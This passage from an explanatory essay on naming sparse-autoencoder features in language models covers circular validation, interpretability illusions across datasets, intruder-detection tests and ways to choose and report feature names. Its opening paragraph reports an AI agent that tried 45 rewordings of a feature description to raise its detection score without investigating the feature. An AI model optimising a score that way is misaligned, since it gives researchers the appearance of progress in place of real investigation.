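A score like this can also become a target. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an AI agent that could test its own descriptions. In one run, it tried 45 rewordings of a description and gained about two points, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several approaches and kept the one with the highest score did better than both the agent and Delphi. If researchers choose a name because it has the highest detection score and then report that score as evidence for the name, their reasoning is still circular, even without a human analyst.

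### One neuron and several datasets

A name can also depend on which texts an analyst reads. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences could seem to share one simple pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another. They attribute this partly to the narrow range of English in each common dataset.

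A feature that responds to any harsh judgement might look like "rude service" in restaurant reviews and "bad acting" in film reviews. Testing the name "rude service" on new restaurant reviews would seem to confirm it. The analyst needs to read texts from several collections before she names the feature, and then test the name on a collection she hasn't used.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead an analyst even within one collection. Meissen and colleagues suggest that a feature for unusually pale tissue may respond most strongly to empty microscope slides, which are also pale. An analyst who named the feature after the slides would miss what it usually detects.

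### Finding the intruder

Features can be evaluated without names. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) asked people and language models to find the intruder among five short excerpts. Four of the excerpts activated the same feature, while the intruder activated other features but not that one. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time.

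Paulo and Belrose did the human part of the test themselves, on 56 features from SAEs for a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four excerpts came from the strongest tenth of the feature's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84, so a language model can do much of this testing.

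The results show that the texts behind most of these features share something a person can notice, but not what it is. With the "therefore" feature, someone who noticed that all four texts were deductions and someone who noticed only that they contained the same word would both reject an excerpt from a recipe.

A deduction without "therefore" would make a better intruder. People looking for deductions could only guess, while people who had noticed the word would still find the intruder. However, the test would have to omit the highlighting. Paulo and Belrose highlighted the active tokens in the four excerpts and random tokens in the intruder, so four highlighted instances of "therefore" would reveal the answer.

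In another version of the test, all five excerpts activated the same feature, four strongly and one weakly. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one up to 51% of the time, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature isn't unusual in having weak activations that look different from its strong ones.

### Ways to choose better names

Independent labellers only help if they also choose the texts, since labelling mistakes aren't the main problem. The person who assembles the test should know the proposed name but not the examples that led to it. She will then draw on her own idea of deduction, which may include a detective's reasoning or a child's argument about bedtime. If her examples also come from logic textbooks, her test is no more independent than the analyst's.

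A second person or a language model can also choose the name. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) used labels to find SAE features, then had a language model rename each feature from the texts that activated it. The original label was kept only as a record of how the feature was found. Broad genre labels often became names for specific narrative operations, and the researchers discarded features that mainly responded to formatting or metadata. However, the language model saw the original labels along with the texts, so the labels could still influence the new names. Showing it only the texts would avoid this.

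Naming the similar concepts before the test makes it harder for the analyst to explain away a bad result. For example, she can write down that the label "deduction" is wrong if the feature is inactive on most deductions that don't use the word "therefore". Otherwise, she might see that result and decide that those deductions were too informal to count.

Neutral identifiers in McDermott's style are easy to adopt because SAE features already have numbers. Researchers could refer to feature 4127 until they have reported the tests, and only then propose a name. Readers would then see the evidence before the name influenced their expectations, though this wouldn't correct a biased test.

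Reports of failed names would help readers judge the ones that passed. Suppose an analyst proposes names for 200 features and 10 of the names are right. If all 10 pass her test and 5% of the wrong names pass too, she will publish about 20 names, and nearly half will be wrong. If she also reports the 180 names that failed, readers can estimate that about 10 wrong names passed. Otherwise, they will probably trust all 20, since the test rejects 95% of wrong names.

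The most direct remedy is to name the feature after what activates it, such as "the word 'therefore'", because such a name overstates the evidence much less. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes what the wording of a claim implies from what the method can establish. The name "deduction" implies that the feature will respond to every kind of deduction, but the analyst established only that it separates certain textbooks from certain news sites.

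Descriptive names have their own problems. Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined were of this kind. Descriptions can also become too long to use. Delphi's description of one feature listed days and time ranges in 89 words, and Parkhamchuk and Payne preferred "temporal information in formal event announcements". Their version is much easier to remember, but it implies that the feature also responds to other kinds of time information in announcements.

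### Why provisional names are still useful

A strict rule against ambitious names would make research harder. An analyst who names a feature "deduction" rather than "Feature 4127" can predict that it will respond to a deduction without "therefore", and then check. Even a wrong name can lead to a better one. The agent built by Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether one feature responded to the word "video" by trying sentences about music videos, and found that the feature responded to recorded evidence.

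McDermott's advice depends on such hypotheses too. Someone who wants to show that G0034 carries out part of understanding must first suppose that it might. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* likewise accepts broad terms, such as "artificial intelligence" in the name of a university department, as statements of aspiration but objects to them in technical arguments.

This defence works as long as everyone remembers that the name is provisional, which is difficult once the name leaves the paper. Paulo and colleagues released labels for several large SAEs with Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up features. Someone who searches a site like this for "deduction" may find the "therefore" feature, take its name as established, and collect textbook deductions to study it. Listing the feature as "deduction (not tested without 'therefore')" could prevent this.
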